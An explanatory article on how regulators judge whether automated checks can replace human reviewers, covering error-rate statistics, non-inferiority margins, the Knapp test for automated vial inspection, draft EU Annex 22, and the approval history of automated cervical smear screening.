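# How regulators decide that an automated check may replace a human reviewer

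## What it means to replace a human reviewer, and how error is measured

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. No doctor reviews the images at the point of care, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the program selects people for referral and does not make a final diagnosis.

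Many rules and established practices require a person to judge something before it goes ahead. For example, an inspector checks a vial of medicine for particles, or a clerk compares a face with a passport. That person is the human reviewer, and an automated check is a machine or program that makes the same judgement. Regulators in several fields have had to decide when an automated check may replace the reviewer, and the question now arises again for AI systems that approve the actions of other AI systems. Regulators must decide what has to be shown about the machine, who has to show it, and what the machine should be compared with. In medicine, the company that wants to sell the device is responsible for running the study and submitting the results to the regulator. It is less settled what the study should contain and what it should compare the device with.

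### Degrees of replacement

In full replacement, the machine decides every case alone, as the retinal program does. In partial replacement, it decides some cases alone or takes over some of the reviews. For example, a machine might clear a quarter of cervical smears while people read the rest. In assistance, the machine advises a person, who makes the decision. AAPC's *Get Ready for These AI Updates in CPT 2023*, written for medical coders, gives the example of software that marks suspicious areas on a breast MRI scan, which a physician then interprets and reports.

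These degrees do not exactly match the labels on products. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Augmentative software produces a clinically meaningful measure, such as a risk score, but doesn't draw its own conclusion. Autonomous software does, but at the lowest of its three levels a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation, so a product labeled "autonomous" can be assistance in the sense used here. At the middle level, the physician can stop the action before it happens. The software starts treatment by itself only at the highest level, and continues unless a physician steps in.

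How much of the human review a machine replaces affects what a study has to measure. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) argued in *Comparative accuracy* that researchers should decide a new medical test's role (replacement, triage or add-on) before they design the study. In triage, the new test comes first and its result determines who gets the existing one. When a machine does triage for human reviewers, the errors that matter most are in the cases it clears, because no person will review them.

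### Error rates, and why rarity matters

To count errors, a study needs an answer to what was true in each case. The reference standard is the best available answer, and a fair study scores both machine and human against it. It need not be perfect, and can be a laboratory result, the judgment of an expert panel or the patient's later history. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) sets the condition that the standard must not use the output of the test under evaluation, since the machine would then be scored partly against its own output.

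Suppose 10,000 cases contain 100 real problems. A human reviewer catches 80 of them and a machine catches 85, but the machine also flags more of the 9,900 sound cases than the reviewer does.

| | Human reviewer | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems caught | 80 | 85 |
| Real problems missed | 20 | 15 |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 198 | 495 |
| Sound cases passed | 9,702 | 9,405 |
| Sensitivity (share of real problems caught) | 80% | 85% |
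| Miss rate (share of real problems let through) | 20% | 15% |
| Specificity (share of sound cases passed) | 98% | 95% |
| False alarm rate (share of sound cases wrongly flagged) | 2% | 5% |
| Share of flagged cases with a real problem | 29% (80 of 278) | 15% (85 of 580) |

The machine's sensitivity is five percentage points higher and its specificity three points lower. It finds five more problems but raises 297 more false alarms, about 59 for each extra problem, an imbalance that the percentage points alone don't show. Whether this is worth it depends on what happens after a false alarm. It may well be if someone only has to glance at a photograph again, but it may not be if each alarm leads to a biopsy or stops a train.

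The imbalance arises because problems are rare. If the error rates were the same but 2,000 of the 10,000 cases had problems, the machine would find 100 more problems than the human and raise 240 more false alarms, or 2.4 for each extra problem found. Four in five of its flags would be right. If only ten of the 10,000 cases had problems, fewer than two in a hundred flags would be right. The same sensitivity and specificity can therefore place very different burdens on whoever handles the flags.

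Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when problems are rare. In the table, the human is right in 97.8% of cases and the machine in 94.9%. A check that passed every case would be right in 99% of them but miss every problem.

### Human reviewers, earlier devices and performance goals

The most direct comparison is between the machine and the people whose work it would take over, with both judging the same cases and scored against the same reference standard. But Bossuyt and colleagues observed that most studies of diagnostic accuracy compare a new test with the reference standard alone and leave out the existing test.

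Measuring how often a machine agrees with human reviewers treats the reviewers' decisions as the truth. FDA warns against reading such a figure as accuracy, and gives an example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have a disease. A new test and an older one give the same result for 211 patients, an agreement of 95.9%, but both are wrong for seven of those 211. The new test misses seven of the 51 sick patients and the older one misses eleven, including six patients whom both tests miss. If the two tests failed independently, they would be expected to miss only one or two of the same patients. A study that used the older test as the standard would not detect those six shared errors.

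Sending an expert only the cases on which machine and human disagree does not give a sound estimate of error. The expert never sees the cases that both got wrong, and every disagreement settled in the new test's favour raises its score. In FDA's example, the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. FDA notes that even flipping a coin instead of asking the expert would raise the figure. A sound estimate requires applying the reference standard to at least a sample of the cases on which machine and human agree.

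Once a regulator has accepted one machine, it often judges the next by comparison with an earlier device. The authorization of IDx-DR created a category in which later products could seek clearance by comparison with it. In 2022 FDA cleared a new version as substantially equivalent to its predecessor, based on a new analysis of data from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc* (2022), a copy of the agency's record. This route is cheaper than a new trial with human readers, but the result depends on how well the earlier device was tested. FDA makes a similar point in its 2013 guidance on the design of device studies. When there is no reference standard, it writes, close agreement with an established device is meaningful only if that device already performs acceptably.

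The remaining comparator is a performance goal, a fixed error limit that the machine must meet regardless of how well human reviewers perform. The trial behind IDx-DR, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, used goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* (2022) lists goals of 82% and 87% for a rival product with the same task. The IDx-DR goals allow fewer missed cases but more false alarms, so neither set is stricter overall.

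A goal is easy to apply and doesn't require a human comparison group. But FDA states that a study without a control group cannot show that a device is better than the alternative, or even that it is not worse. The agency wrote this about studies of patients' health outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy. A machine that meets a goal of catching 85% of problems might replace reviewers who catch 75% or reviewers who catch 95%. FDA also prefers goals set by a scientific society or a standards body to those a company proposes for its own product, and it warns that goals become outdated as technology improves.

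### Confidence intervals

A study can only estimate a check's true error rate from the cases it includes. According to the EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, the estimate is less precise when the study has fewer participants. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

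In FDA's example, the new test detects 44 of 51 sick patients, or 86.3%, with a confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. In the retinal trial, which had 198 patients with disease, sensitivity was 87.2%, with an interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial's interval is half as wide because it had nearly four times as many patients with disease, and halving the width usually takes about that many more. The trial's estimate lies above its goal of 85%, but the lower end of the interval lies below it. A regulator who required the whole interval to lie above 85% would have reached a different verdict, so a goal is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

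How precisely sensitivity can be estimated depends on the number of real problems, not the total number of cases. The machine in the table judged 10,000 cases, but only 100 were real problems, so the confidence interval around its 85% sensitivity runs from about 77% to 91%. The human's interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The two intervals overlap so much that the machine's lead of five problems could easily be due to chance.

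The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. If the test set contains only healthy people and people with advanced disease, without the difficult cases in between, both the machine and the human reviewer will look more accurate than they are. A larger test set of the same kind will narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

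To claim superiority, a company must show that the machine is better than the comparator by more than chance would explain. Non-inferiority is a weaker claim, that the machine is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Drug regulators have worked out the method in most detail. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains both claims through the confidence interval for the difference between new and old treatments. The whole interval must lie above zero to show superiority, but only above the margin, a number somewhat below zero, to show non-inferiority.

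If the margin is five percentage points on sensitivity, and the machine caught 85% of real problems while the human caught 80%, the difference is plus 5. With 100 real problems, the simplest formula gives an interval from minus 5.5 to plus 15.5. (The formula treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of cases; when both judge the same cases, the interval is usually narrower.) The lower end is just below minus 5, so the study fails to show non-inferiority even though the machine did better. With 400 problems and the same percentages, the interval would run from about minus 0.3 to plus 10.3, which is enough to show non-inferiority but not superiority. With 1,000, it would run from about plus 1.7 to plus 8.3, which is enough to show both.

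A machine can also pass as non-inferior when it is plainly worse. The machine in the table is three points worse on specificity, and because 9,900 sound cases give a narrow interval, the difference almost certainly lies between 2.5 and 3.5 points. It therefore passes if the margin is five points. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives an example of the same outcome for drugs. "Non-inferior" thus does not mean "as good as", and the decision depends heavily on the choice of margin. Losses can also add up if each new device may be up to five points worse than whatever it replaces. Three generations that each lose four points end twelve points below the original human reviewers.

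EMA warns that careless work makes a false claim of non-inferiority more likely, because anything that blurs the difference between new and old makes them look alike. This is not true of claims of superiority. In a drug trial without a placebo group, researchers must also assume that the older drug worked as well as usual. In a study of reviewers, the reference standard shows how many problems they caught, but not whether they caught as many as they would on an ordinary working day. If reviewers who normally catch 80% of problems catch only 65% in an unfamiliar test set, a mediocre machine can match them.

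### When no failures have occurred

Some checks guard against events so rare or serious that the study contains no failures, but this does not mean the failure rate is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the statistician Hanley's rule that if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

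The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each case fails with probability p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A machine that has caught all of 100 known problems may therefore still miss up to about 3% of such problems. One miss among the n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

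Strict limits on error require very large studies. To support a miss rate below one in 1,000, a machine must catch 3,000 real problems without a miss. If one case in a hundred is a real problem, that takes 300,000 ordinary cases. Testers often save time by adding known problems to the test set, but these may not resemble the problems the machine will meet in use. The calculation assumes that they do, and that one miss does not make another more likely.

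The limit is also a deliberately cautious upper bound rather than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such a bound can backfire when used in a further decision, and recommends combining the new data with what people already knew. Suppose a machine has missed none of 100 problems and the human reviewer misses 2%. A regulator who used the upper limit of 3% as the machine's miss rate would keep the human, even if long experience with similar machines pointed to a rate far below 2%. It is hard to agree on how much weight to give that experience, since the company that built the machine will often have most of it.

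## Injectable drugs: the machine must match measured human inspectors

Manufacturers of injectable drugs inspect every filled vial, ampoule and syringe for particles, cracks and other defects. They must use a qualified method and reject any container in which they find visible particles. FDA's *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) cites case reports that link such particles to infections, blocked blood vessels and inflammation at the injection site. This guidance was still a draft in mid-2025, according to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association.

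Trained inspectors check injectable drugs by eye. Under the US standard, they look at each container for five seconds against a black background and five against a white one, in bright light and without magnification, according to a 2022 presentation that FDA hosts. They still miss defects, and may reject a vial on one pass and accept it on the next. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, calls visual inspection "a probabilistic process" in *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*. The chance of detection varies with the size, shape, colour and density of the particle, and with the container. Anyone deciding whether a machine matches the inspectors must therefore first measure how often the inspectors detect defects.

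### What the rules require of a machine

Under Annex 1 to the EU's guide on good manufacturing practice, revised in 2022, automated inspection of sterile medicines should detect known defects and "be equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods". PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, uses the same wording in its *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023). The previous EU text set no such standard. It only required manufacturers to validate alternative methods and check the equipment at intervals, as quoted in *A View on the Revised Annex 1 Requirements on Visual Inspection Processes* by Burazer, Artau and colleagues.

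In the United States, USP's chapter 790 on visible particles is mandatory, and chapter 1790 is a non-mandatory explanation of it, according to ECA Academy's *USP monograph <1790> "Visual Inspection of Injections" comes into force*. The revised 2015 draft of chapter 1790 advised manufacturers to validate a fully automatic system by comparing it with manual inspection under USP's conditions, as ECA Academy's *Revised USP Chapter <1790> on Visual Inspection published* reports.

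The European rule therefore compares the machine with human inspectors and sets no fixed miss rate. One reason may be that nobody knows which miss rate would be safe. Before chapter 790 took effect, the inspection specialist John Shabushnig told PharmTech, a trade magazine, that there were no good clinical studies of the risk from small numbers of visible particles and that companies had to rely on anecdotal reports. Matching human inspectors at least keeps the risk near its existing level, even if that level is unknown.

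### The Knapp test

Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published the most common method for comparing a machine with human inspectors in 1980. *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), from the industry association A3P, describes how LEO Pharma used the method for a new machine at its plant in Vernouillet, France.

The company first made a test kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle and 90% were sound. The particles varied in size and were of types known from production, including glass, steel, plastic, fibres and rubber from piston seals. Five inspectors each checked the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts on every container. A container's detection probability is the share of those verdicts that were rejections. Containers with a probability of 70% or more are in the reject zone, those between 30% and 70% are in the gray zone, and the rest are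 in the acceptance zone.

After the human inspections, the machine inspects the same kit repeatedly. Let hᵢ be the share of human inspections that reject container i, and mᵢ the share of machine inspections that do. The human score is the average of hᵢ across the reject zone, which is the set of containers with hᵢ of 0.7 or more. The machine's score is the average of mᵢ across the same containers, and the machine passes if its score is at least the human score.

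Suppose a kit has 100 containers, ten of them with a particle. The table shows invented results for those ten.

| Container | Particle | Human detection rate | Machine detection rate | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large glass | 100% | 100% | Reject |
| B | Steel | 96% | 100% | Reject |
| C | Dark rubber | 90% | 98% | Reject |
| D | Long fibre | 84% | 60% | Reject |
| E | Small rubber | 76% | 94% | Reject |
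| F | Small glass | 70% | 90% | Reject |
| G | Clear plastic | 56% | 92% | Gray |
| H | Short fibre | 40% | 10% | Gray |
| I | Tiny glass | 20% | 80% | Acceptance |
| J | Tiny plastic | 4% | 0% | Acceptance |

Across the six containers in the reject zone, people score 86.0% and the machine scores 90.3%, so the machine passes.

The main strength of this design is that it measures human error instead of assuming there is none. It also doesn't need a perfect reference standard. Experts don't have to agree on when a faint speck becomes a defect, because the inspectors' repeated verdicts determine which containers count.

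The human score is also unlikely to be too low. A container that people catch 65% of the time in the long run has a 28% chance of reaching 70% in 50 independent inspections. Such containers enter the reject zone only when the inspectors were lucky, which slightly raises the human average but not the machine's. The inspectors may also be unusually alert. Annex 1 asks manufacturers to consider fatigue when they qualify inspectors, but Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an industry guide, doubt that a test can reproduce fatigue. Inspectors whose jobs depend on the result are nervous, and nervousness counteracts tiredness. If so, the machine has to match people performing better than they would at the end of an ordinary shift.

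### What a passing score can hide

A second machine with the same results for containers A to F would also score 90.3% and pass, even if it never detected G, H, I or J. Over all ten defective containers, it would detect 54.2% on average, against 63.6% for people. It would let through more particles of the kind in container G, which people catch about half the time. LEO Pharma could look at the machine's results outside the reject zone, but only for information. The first machine's score also leaves out the tiny glass particle, which that machine catches four times as often as people do.

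Averaging across the reject zone can also hide a weakness for one type of defect. The machine in the table is much worse than people at finding the long fibre. If such fibres made up half of the defects in production, and the other five types in the reject zone made up a tenth each, people would catch 85.2% and the machine 78.2%. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing detection rates within each defect category, which would expose the problem if fibres had a category of their own.

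The defects in the kit also have to resemble those found in production. Under Annex 1, manufacturers should keep a library of all known defect classes, and Posset and colleagues advise adding new defects to the kit as they appear. They also suggest that people re-inspect part of a batch, for example 5,000 units, after the machine. This tests the machine on real production, but it can only reveal defects that people can see.

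More runs cannot make up for a test kit with too little variety. A3P explains how to calculate the number of runs from tables by Knapp and the statistician Lee Abramson. If people and machine both score 88%, a kit with 80 containers in the reject zone needs 12 runs and one with 30 needs 31. Both come to a little over 900 inspections, but 30 containers represent fewer variations of size, shape and position than 80 do. A machine that overlooks a fibre once will often overlook it again, a point Posset and colleagues make about defects missed when a faulty batch is re-inspected. The calculation therefore gives much more confidence about the containers in the kit than about defects the kit doesn't contain.

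The pass rule doesn't count false rejects, so a machine that rejected every container would score 100%. Knapp and Kushner's original procedure did consider the cost of discarding good containers, but as a separate criterion. ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* notes that raising the chance of detection also raises the false reject rate. For human inspectors, Posset and colleagues suggest limiting false rejects to, for example, 5% to 10% of sound containers. At 5%, a batch of 100,000 sound vials would lose 5,000. The manufacturer bears most of this cost and so has its own reason to control it, which makes a regulatory limit less pressing than in medical screening.

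A machine can also reject a defective container for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contained harmless air bubbles, and the company wanted to be sure that the machine was rejecting defective containers because of the particles, not the bubbles. Checking this meant going through about 4,000 saved image sequences, so the company looked for a way to reduce the number of runs.

Posset and colleagues allow a "grey channel" for containers on which the machine's result is unclear. These containers can rest before a second inspection, since bubbles may disappear, and people can examine small scratches that the machine cannot classify. If people inspect some of these containers, the machine only partly replaces human inspectors.

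### Challenge sets and samples

The Knapp test measures performance once. For routine use, Annex 1 says manufacturers should test the machine with representative defects before start-up and "at regular intervals throughout the batch". They do this with a challenge set, a small group of containers with known defects that the machine should reject.

Burazer and colleagues, who work for four drug companies, object to stopping a batch for such tests. Staff would have to clear the line, run the challenge set, count its containers back out and restart the machine. Each interruption risks leaving a deliberately defective container among the product. They propose testing the machine before each batch, and during it only after events such as a breakdown or unplanned maintenance. ECA Academy's *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* describes testing before and after the batch as the usual practice.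 If the machine passes both tests, ECA Academy considers it reasonable to conclude that the machine performed acceptably in between.

This is a loose reading of "throughout the batch", but the risk of mix-ups is a serious argument for it. A failed test at the end still protects patients, because the manufacturer has not yet released the batch and can inspect it again. The final test would miss a fault that appears during the batch and disappears before the end, so Burazer and colleagues rely on the machine's continuous monitoring of its own lighting and camera position to catch such faults.

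Challenge sets also test less than the Knapp test. ECA Academy describes them as a check that the cameras, lighting and settings work, and Posset and colleagues allow a smaller set of more obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers. A machine that had become slightly worse at finding small particles could still pass.

People therefore still inspect a random sample of the containers the machine has accepted. Posset and colleagues recommend releasing a batch only if the sample contains no critical defects, such as cracks that could let in bacteria, and less serious defects stay within set limits. If the sample exceeds a limit, the manufacturer re-inspects the whole batch and takes a second sample, with tighter limits. Under Annex 1, any critical defect among accepted containers should trigger an investigation, because it may mean that the original inspection failed.

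A sample from one batch is a weak check on rare defects. Under the typical plan in the presentation that FDA hosts, the sample has a 90% chance of failing the batch only when 2.3% to 3.3% of containers are defective. If a sample of 500 contains no critical defects, the critical defect rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule, or 600 vials in a batch of 100,000. Results accumulate over many batches, however, and Posset and colleagues suggest that manufacturers track the trend as continuing evidence of how well the machine performs.

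### Systems based on machine learning

Conventional inspection software applies rules that engineers design, such as limits on the size or contrast of a spot. Newer systems use neural networks, which learn from example images, and test containers for these systems are harder to choose. Manufacturers often produce defective samples artificially because real ones are scarce. ECA Academy warns that a network may learn to recognize signs of how a sample was made instead of the defect itself. For example, a real freeze-dried drug can have reflective crystals, while a plaster imitation is matte. A network relying on this difference could do well on the test kit and fail in production.

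European regulators proposed rules for such systems in July 2025 in *Annex 22*, a draft they share with PIC/S. It covers models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. An image classifier for vials can meet both conditions. The draft excludes large language models from critical uses, but *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that EMA held a workshop in summer 2026 on safeguards that might allow generative models. The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was not yet final on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year.

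Under a clause headed "No decrease", the acceptance criteria for a model should be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". Drapeau objects that most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human processes they want to automate. Manufacturers that have run a Knapp test are an exception. The clause also applies when a neural network replaces an older machine. If that machine was better than people, the network has to match it, whereas Annex 1 alone would let performance fall to the human level.

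Several other clauses address weaknesses of the Knapp test. Where relevant, manufacturers should set criteria for subgroups such as types of defect, and have enough test data for each. They should also review which features of an image led to a decision. This could reveal that a network is reacting to bubbles or plaster. They should generally not use the same containers to train a model and to run its final test, so they will need more examples of rare defects.

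The draft also asks for test labels with a very high degree of correctness, which several experts or a laboratory test might confirm. This is a larger departure from the Knapp test, because a vial with a real glass particle would count as defective even if people noticed the particle only one time in five. Scoring people and the machine against such labels would reveal the defects that both miss.

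Once a model is in use, manufacturers should watch for changes in its performance and its inputs. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example from a related task, in which a company used a model to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents and quality staff approved each rating. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it rated every incident at a packaging site as medium or low, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and the company noticed the error only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

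## Cervical smears: letting a quarter of slides go without human reading

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide and stained so that a laboratory can look for cancer and the changes that precede it. In the United States the human reviewer is a cytotechnologist, a technician trained to judge cells under a microscope. Reading one slide takes five to ten minutes, according to TriPath Imaging's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report of a company that sold screening machines. A slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells. About 92% of slides are negative, 5% show atypical cells of uncertain significance, 2% show low-grade lesions, and high-grade lesions and cancer each appear in less than 1%. Suspicious slides go to a pathologist for the final diagnosis, but usually nobody looks again at a slide the cytotechnologist has passed as normal.

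According to TriPath Imaging, laboratories report between 5% and 55% of abnormal smears as normal. About 60% of these misses come from poor sampling or slide preparation, which no reader can correct, and about 40% from reading errors. Abnormal cells are easiest to overlook when there are few of them. In *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006), the pathologist R. Marshall Austin cites Australian data in which slides with 50 or fewer abnormal cells were 25 times as likely to be misread as negative.

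US rules address fatigue and reading errors by limiting a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day and requiring laboratories to reread 10% of the slides judged negative. If a laboratory chooses these slides at random, it will reread only about a tenth of those it wrongly judged negative. A machine that picks the slides most likely to be abnormal could find more errors with the same amount of rereading.

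### From second reader to first reader

FDA first approved AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath of Redmond, Washington, to choose which slides a laboratory would reread. The approval, in September 1995, covered only slides that a cytologist had already classified as normal (FDA, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System*, 1996). If the machine chose badly, the laboratory would lose some of the benefit of rereading, but a person would still have read every slide once.

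NeoPath then asked FDA to let AutoPap read first and clear about a third of slides without any human reading. In September 1996 FDA's outside advisers voted 8–1 against the request. In the company's study of about 700 specimens, people had missed 173 abnormal slides and the machine 37, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pap results not left up to computers* (1996). The advisers accepted that AutoPap was good at detecting one type of cervical cancer, but not that NeoPath had shown it to be as good as people at finding precancerous changes, the stage at which a complete cure is most likely. The panel's chairman, Timothy O'Leary, pointed out that an error of 1% or 2% across 60 million smears a year would add a great many mistakes.

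The 700 specimens cannot have been an ordinary sample. At the usual rate of abnormality, they would have included fewer than 60 abnormal slides, yet people missed 173. NeoPath must have used a set rich in abnormal slides, and perhaps in slides that people were already known to have misread. Such a set can show that a machine catches some human errors, but it can't show how often the machine would miss abnormal slides that people normally catch.

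FDA had already said in its *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994) that companies could use stored slides to compare computer reading with human reading, but that it would treat such work only as a feasibility study. The panel now asked for prospective studies, which collect slides as they arrive, to compare conventional review with AutoPap review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

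### The new study

NeoPath added prospective data to its application in August 1997. The panel unanimously recommended approval, with conditions, in January 1998, and FDA approved AutoPap as a first reader on May 5.

Sources differ on the size of the study. Medtech Insight's *In Brief*, written before the panel met, gives about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives more than 25,000, from five laboratories. Neither article explains the difference. The larger figure may include slides that were later excluded, for example because they could not be scanned, but this is a guess.

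*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes the design. A cytotechnologist first read each slide as in routine practice, and the laboratory reread a random 10% for quality control. AutoPap then ranked the same slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The laboratories filed the lowest-ranking 25% or so as normal. Cytotechnologists read the rest with access to the machine's score for each slide, and about 15% of the highest-ranking slides had a second reading.

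Practice with AutoPap was superior at detecting slides with atypical cells or worse and slides with low-grade lesions or worse. It was equivalent at identifying slides of inadequate quality, and it improved specificity. The result for low-grade lesions or worse bears directly on the 1996 panel's request for proof on precancerous changes, but it does not separate high-grade lesions, which are rarer and more dangerous, from low-grade ones.

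The reference standard was a further review of slides on which the two arms disagreed about the diagnosis or the quality of the sample. Reviewing only these slides can show which arm found more abnormal slides, because an abnormal slide that both missed lowers both totals equally, but it can't give either arm's true miss rate. FDA's 1994 guidance ranked patients' later outcomes and biopsies above any rereading of slides. But rereading is a reasonable standard for a machine that replaces only the reader, since neither the reader nor the machine can find cells that are not on the slide.

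The study compared two complete ways of working, so the gain may not have come from leaving some slides unread. Suppose 500 of 10,000 slides are abnormal, and people catch 80% of the abnormal slides they read, whether on a first or a second reading. Suppose also that the machine clears ten abnormal slides, people miss 98 of the other 490, and the machine's ranking sends 60 of those 98 to a second reading.

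| Invented example | Routine practice | Practice with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides cleared without human reading | 0 | 10 |
| Caught on first human reading | 400 | 392 |
| Caught on second human reading | 8 | 48 |
| Total caught | 408 | 440 |

The new practice catches 32 more abnormal slides, even though people would have caught eight of the ten abnormal slides that the machine cleared. If people first read all 10,000 slides and the machine only chose which ones to reread, about 448 abnormal slides would be caught. A study of this kind can therefore show that women are better off than before, but not that clearing slides unread does no harm. The first finding may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to allow the whole package.

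### Why the limits helped

FDA's approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows AutoPap to identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. AutoPap must also select at least 15% for a second manual review, and laboratories may not use it on slides they designate "high risk".

The 25% limit confined the machine's decisions to the slides it ranked as least likely to be abnormal. NeoPath's chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had made "a strategic decision" not to request the highest share it thought AutoPap could handle. He said the company could demonstrate superiority at 25% and hoped to win approval for higher shares as the software improved. The limit also reduced the scale of the harm O'Leary had feared. An error rate of 1% or 2% would mean 600,000 to 1.2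 million mistakes across 60 million smears, but 150,000 to 300,000 across a quarter of them.

The second manual review could recover slides that people had misread, as in the invented example. These offset the abnormal slides that the machine had cleared, which the review could not recover. Without the review, NeoPath would have had to show that the machine cleared almost no slides that people would have caught, which is much harder to establish when abnormal slides are rare.

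Excluding high-risk women kept the machine from clearing slides in the groups where doing so is most dangerous. If the machine clears 2% of abnormal slides, and 5% of all slides are abnormal, 10 in every 10,000 slides will be abnormal and not read by a human. If 20% are abnormal, the number rises to 40.

Some laboratories objected to this exclusion and asked Titus why, if automated screening is an improvement, the women at highest risk should get the less effective method. One of these critics said FDA had argued that adding high-risk slides would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. The critic replied that the threshold for clearing a slide was fixed, so a slide that scored above it would still go to a person. A fixed threshold addresses the concern about ranking, but including high-risk slides might still increase the number of abnormal slides that score below it. One laboratory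 ran its high-risk slides through the machine and then had people read all of them, which kept the benefit of the ranking without the risk of clearing slides unread. The original approval did not allow this, and laboratories would discuss such practices only anonymously.

The machine was technically able to clear more than 25% of slides. NeoPath had become part of TriPath Imaging in 1999, and TriPath expected laboratories outside the United States to clear up to 50%. Titus reports that many European laboratories did so. Two American laboratories that Titus describes, one at the health provider Kaiser and one at Massachusetts General Hospital, left about a fifth of their slides unread by people. Kaiser's laboratory also reported finding 53 additional high-grade lesions or early cancers in one year with the machine.

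Reviewers in Britain and New Zealand found the evidence for automation weaker than FDA had. In *Cervical screening programmes*, Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005) searched the literature to the end of 2000 for the British health service and found very little rigorous research. The results were arguably most compatible with machines and people performing equally well, but they considered them insufficient to recommend automation. In a New Zealand review, *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices*, Broadstock concluded that nobody could reliably determine the new devices' sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers were considering whether a national program should buy the technology, whereas FDA was deciding whether a company could sell it.

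### Later systems keep a person on every slide

The ThinPrep Imaging System, made by Cytyc and later sold by Hologic, scans the slide and directs the cytotechnologist to 22 small areas. If they see nothing abnormal there, the reading is finished. Otherwise they examine the whole slide.

Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* describes a trial at four laboratories with 9,550 women in the main analysis. Cytotechnologists read each slide manually and then, 48 days later, with the system. Three independent pathologists judged every slide on which the two readings differed, every slide that both called abnormal, and a random 5% of those that both called normal. The random sample corrects the weakness in AutoPap's reference standard. Three of its 428 slides had atypical cells, which suggests that both methods missed about 60 such slides among the 8,550 they agreed were normal.

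In January 2024 the FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system, which uses a neural network to search a digital image of the slide. The system shows the reviewer a gallery of 30 images of cells or cell clusters, with more available on request, beside an image of the whole slide. The reviewer must look at the entire gallery before giving a diagnosis, and must go back to the glass slide if in doubt. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* reports a study that compared reading with the system to manual reading on 1,994 slides from four sites.

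| Sensitivity | ThinPrep trial: manual | ThinPrep trial: with system | Genius study: manual | Genius study: with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| High-grade lesion or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 81.5% |

The gains in the Genius study were statistically significant, but specificity was slightly lower. In the ThinPrep trial, the apparent gain for high-grade lesions could have been due to chance, as the confidence interval ran from minus 1.1 to plus 12.6 points. The clear gain was for atypical cells or worse, from 75.6% to 82.0%. A reviewer who called a high-grade lesion low-grade counts as having missed it in the second row, although the woman would still have had follow-up, so these figures do not mean that a fifth of high-grade lesions went unnoticed.

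Because all of these figures come from a person working with a machine, they don't directly measure how well the Genius network would do if it cleared slides alone. A company that wanted to give the network more autonomy would need a different study.

The preference for assisting human readers has lasted. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,920 women in China in which a person still read every slide, and AI raised the sensitivity of four non-expert readers from 71.3% to 85.7%.

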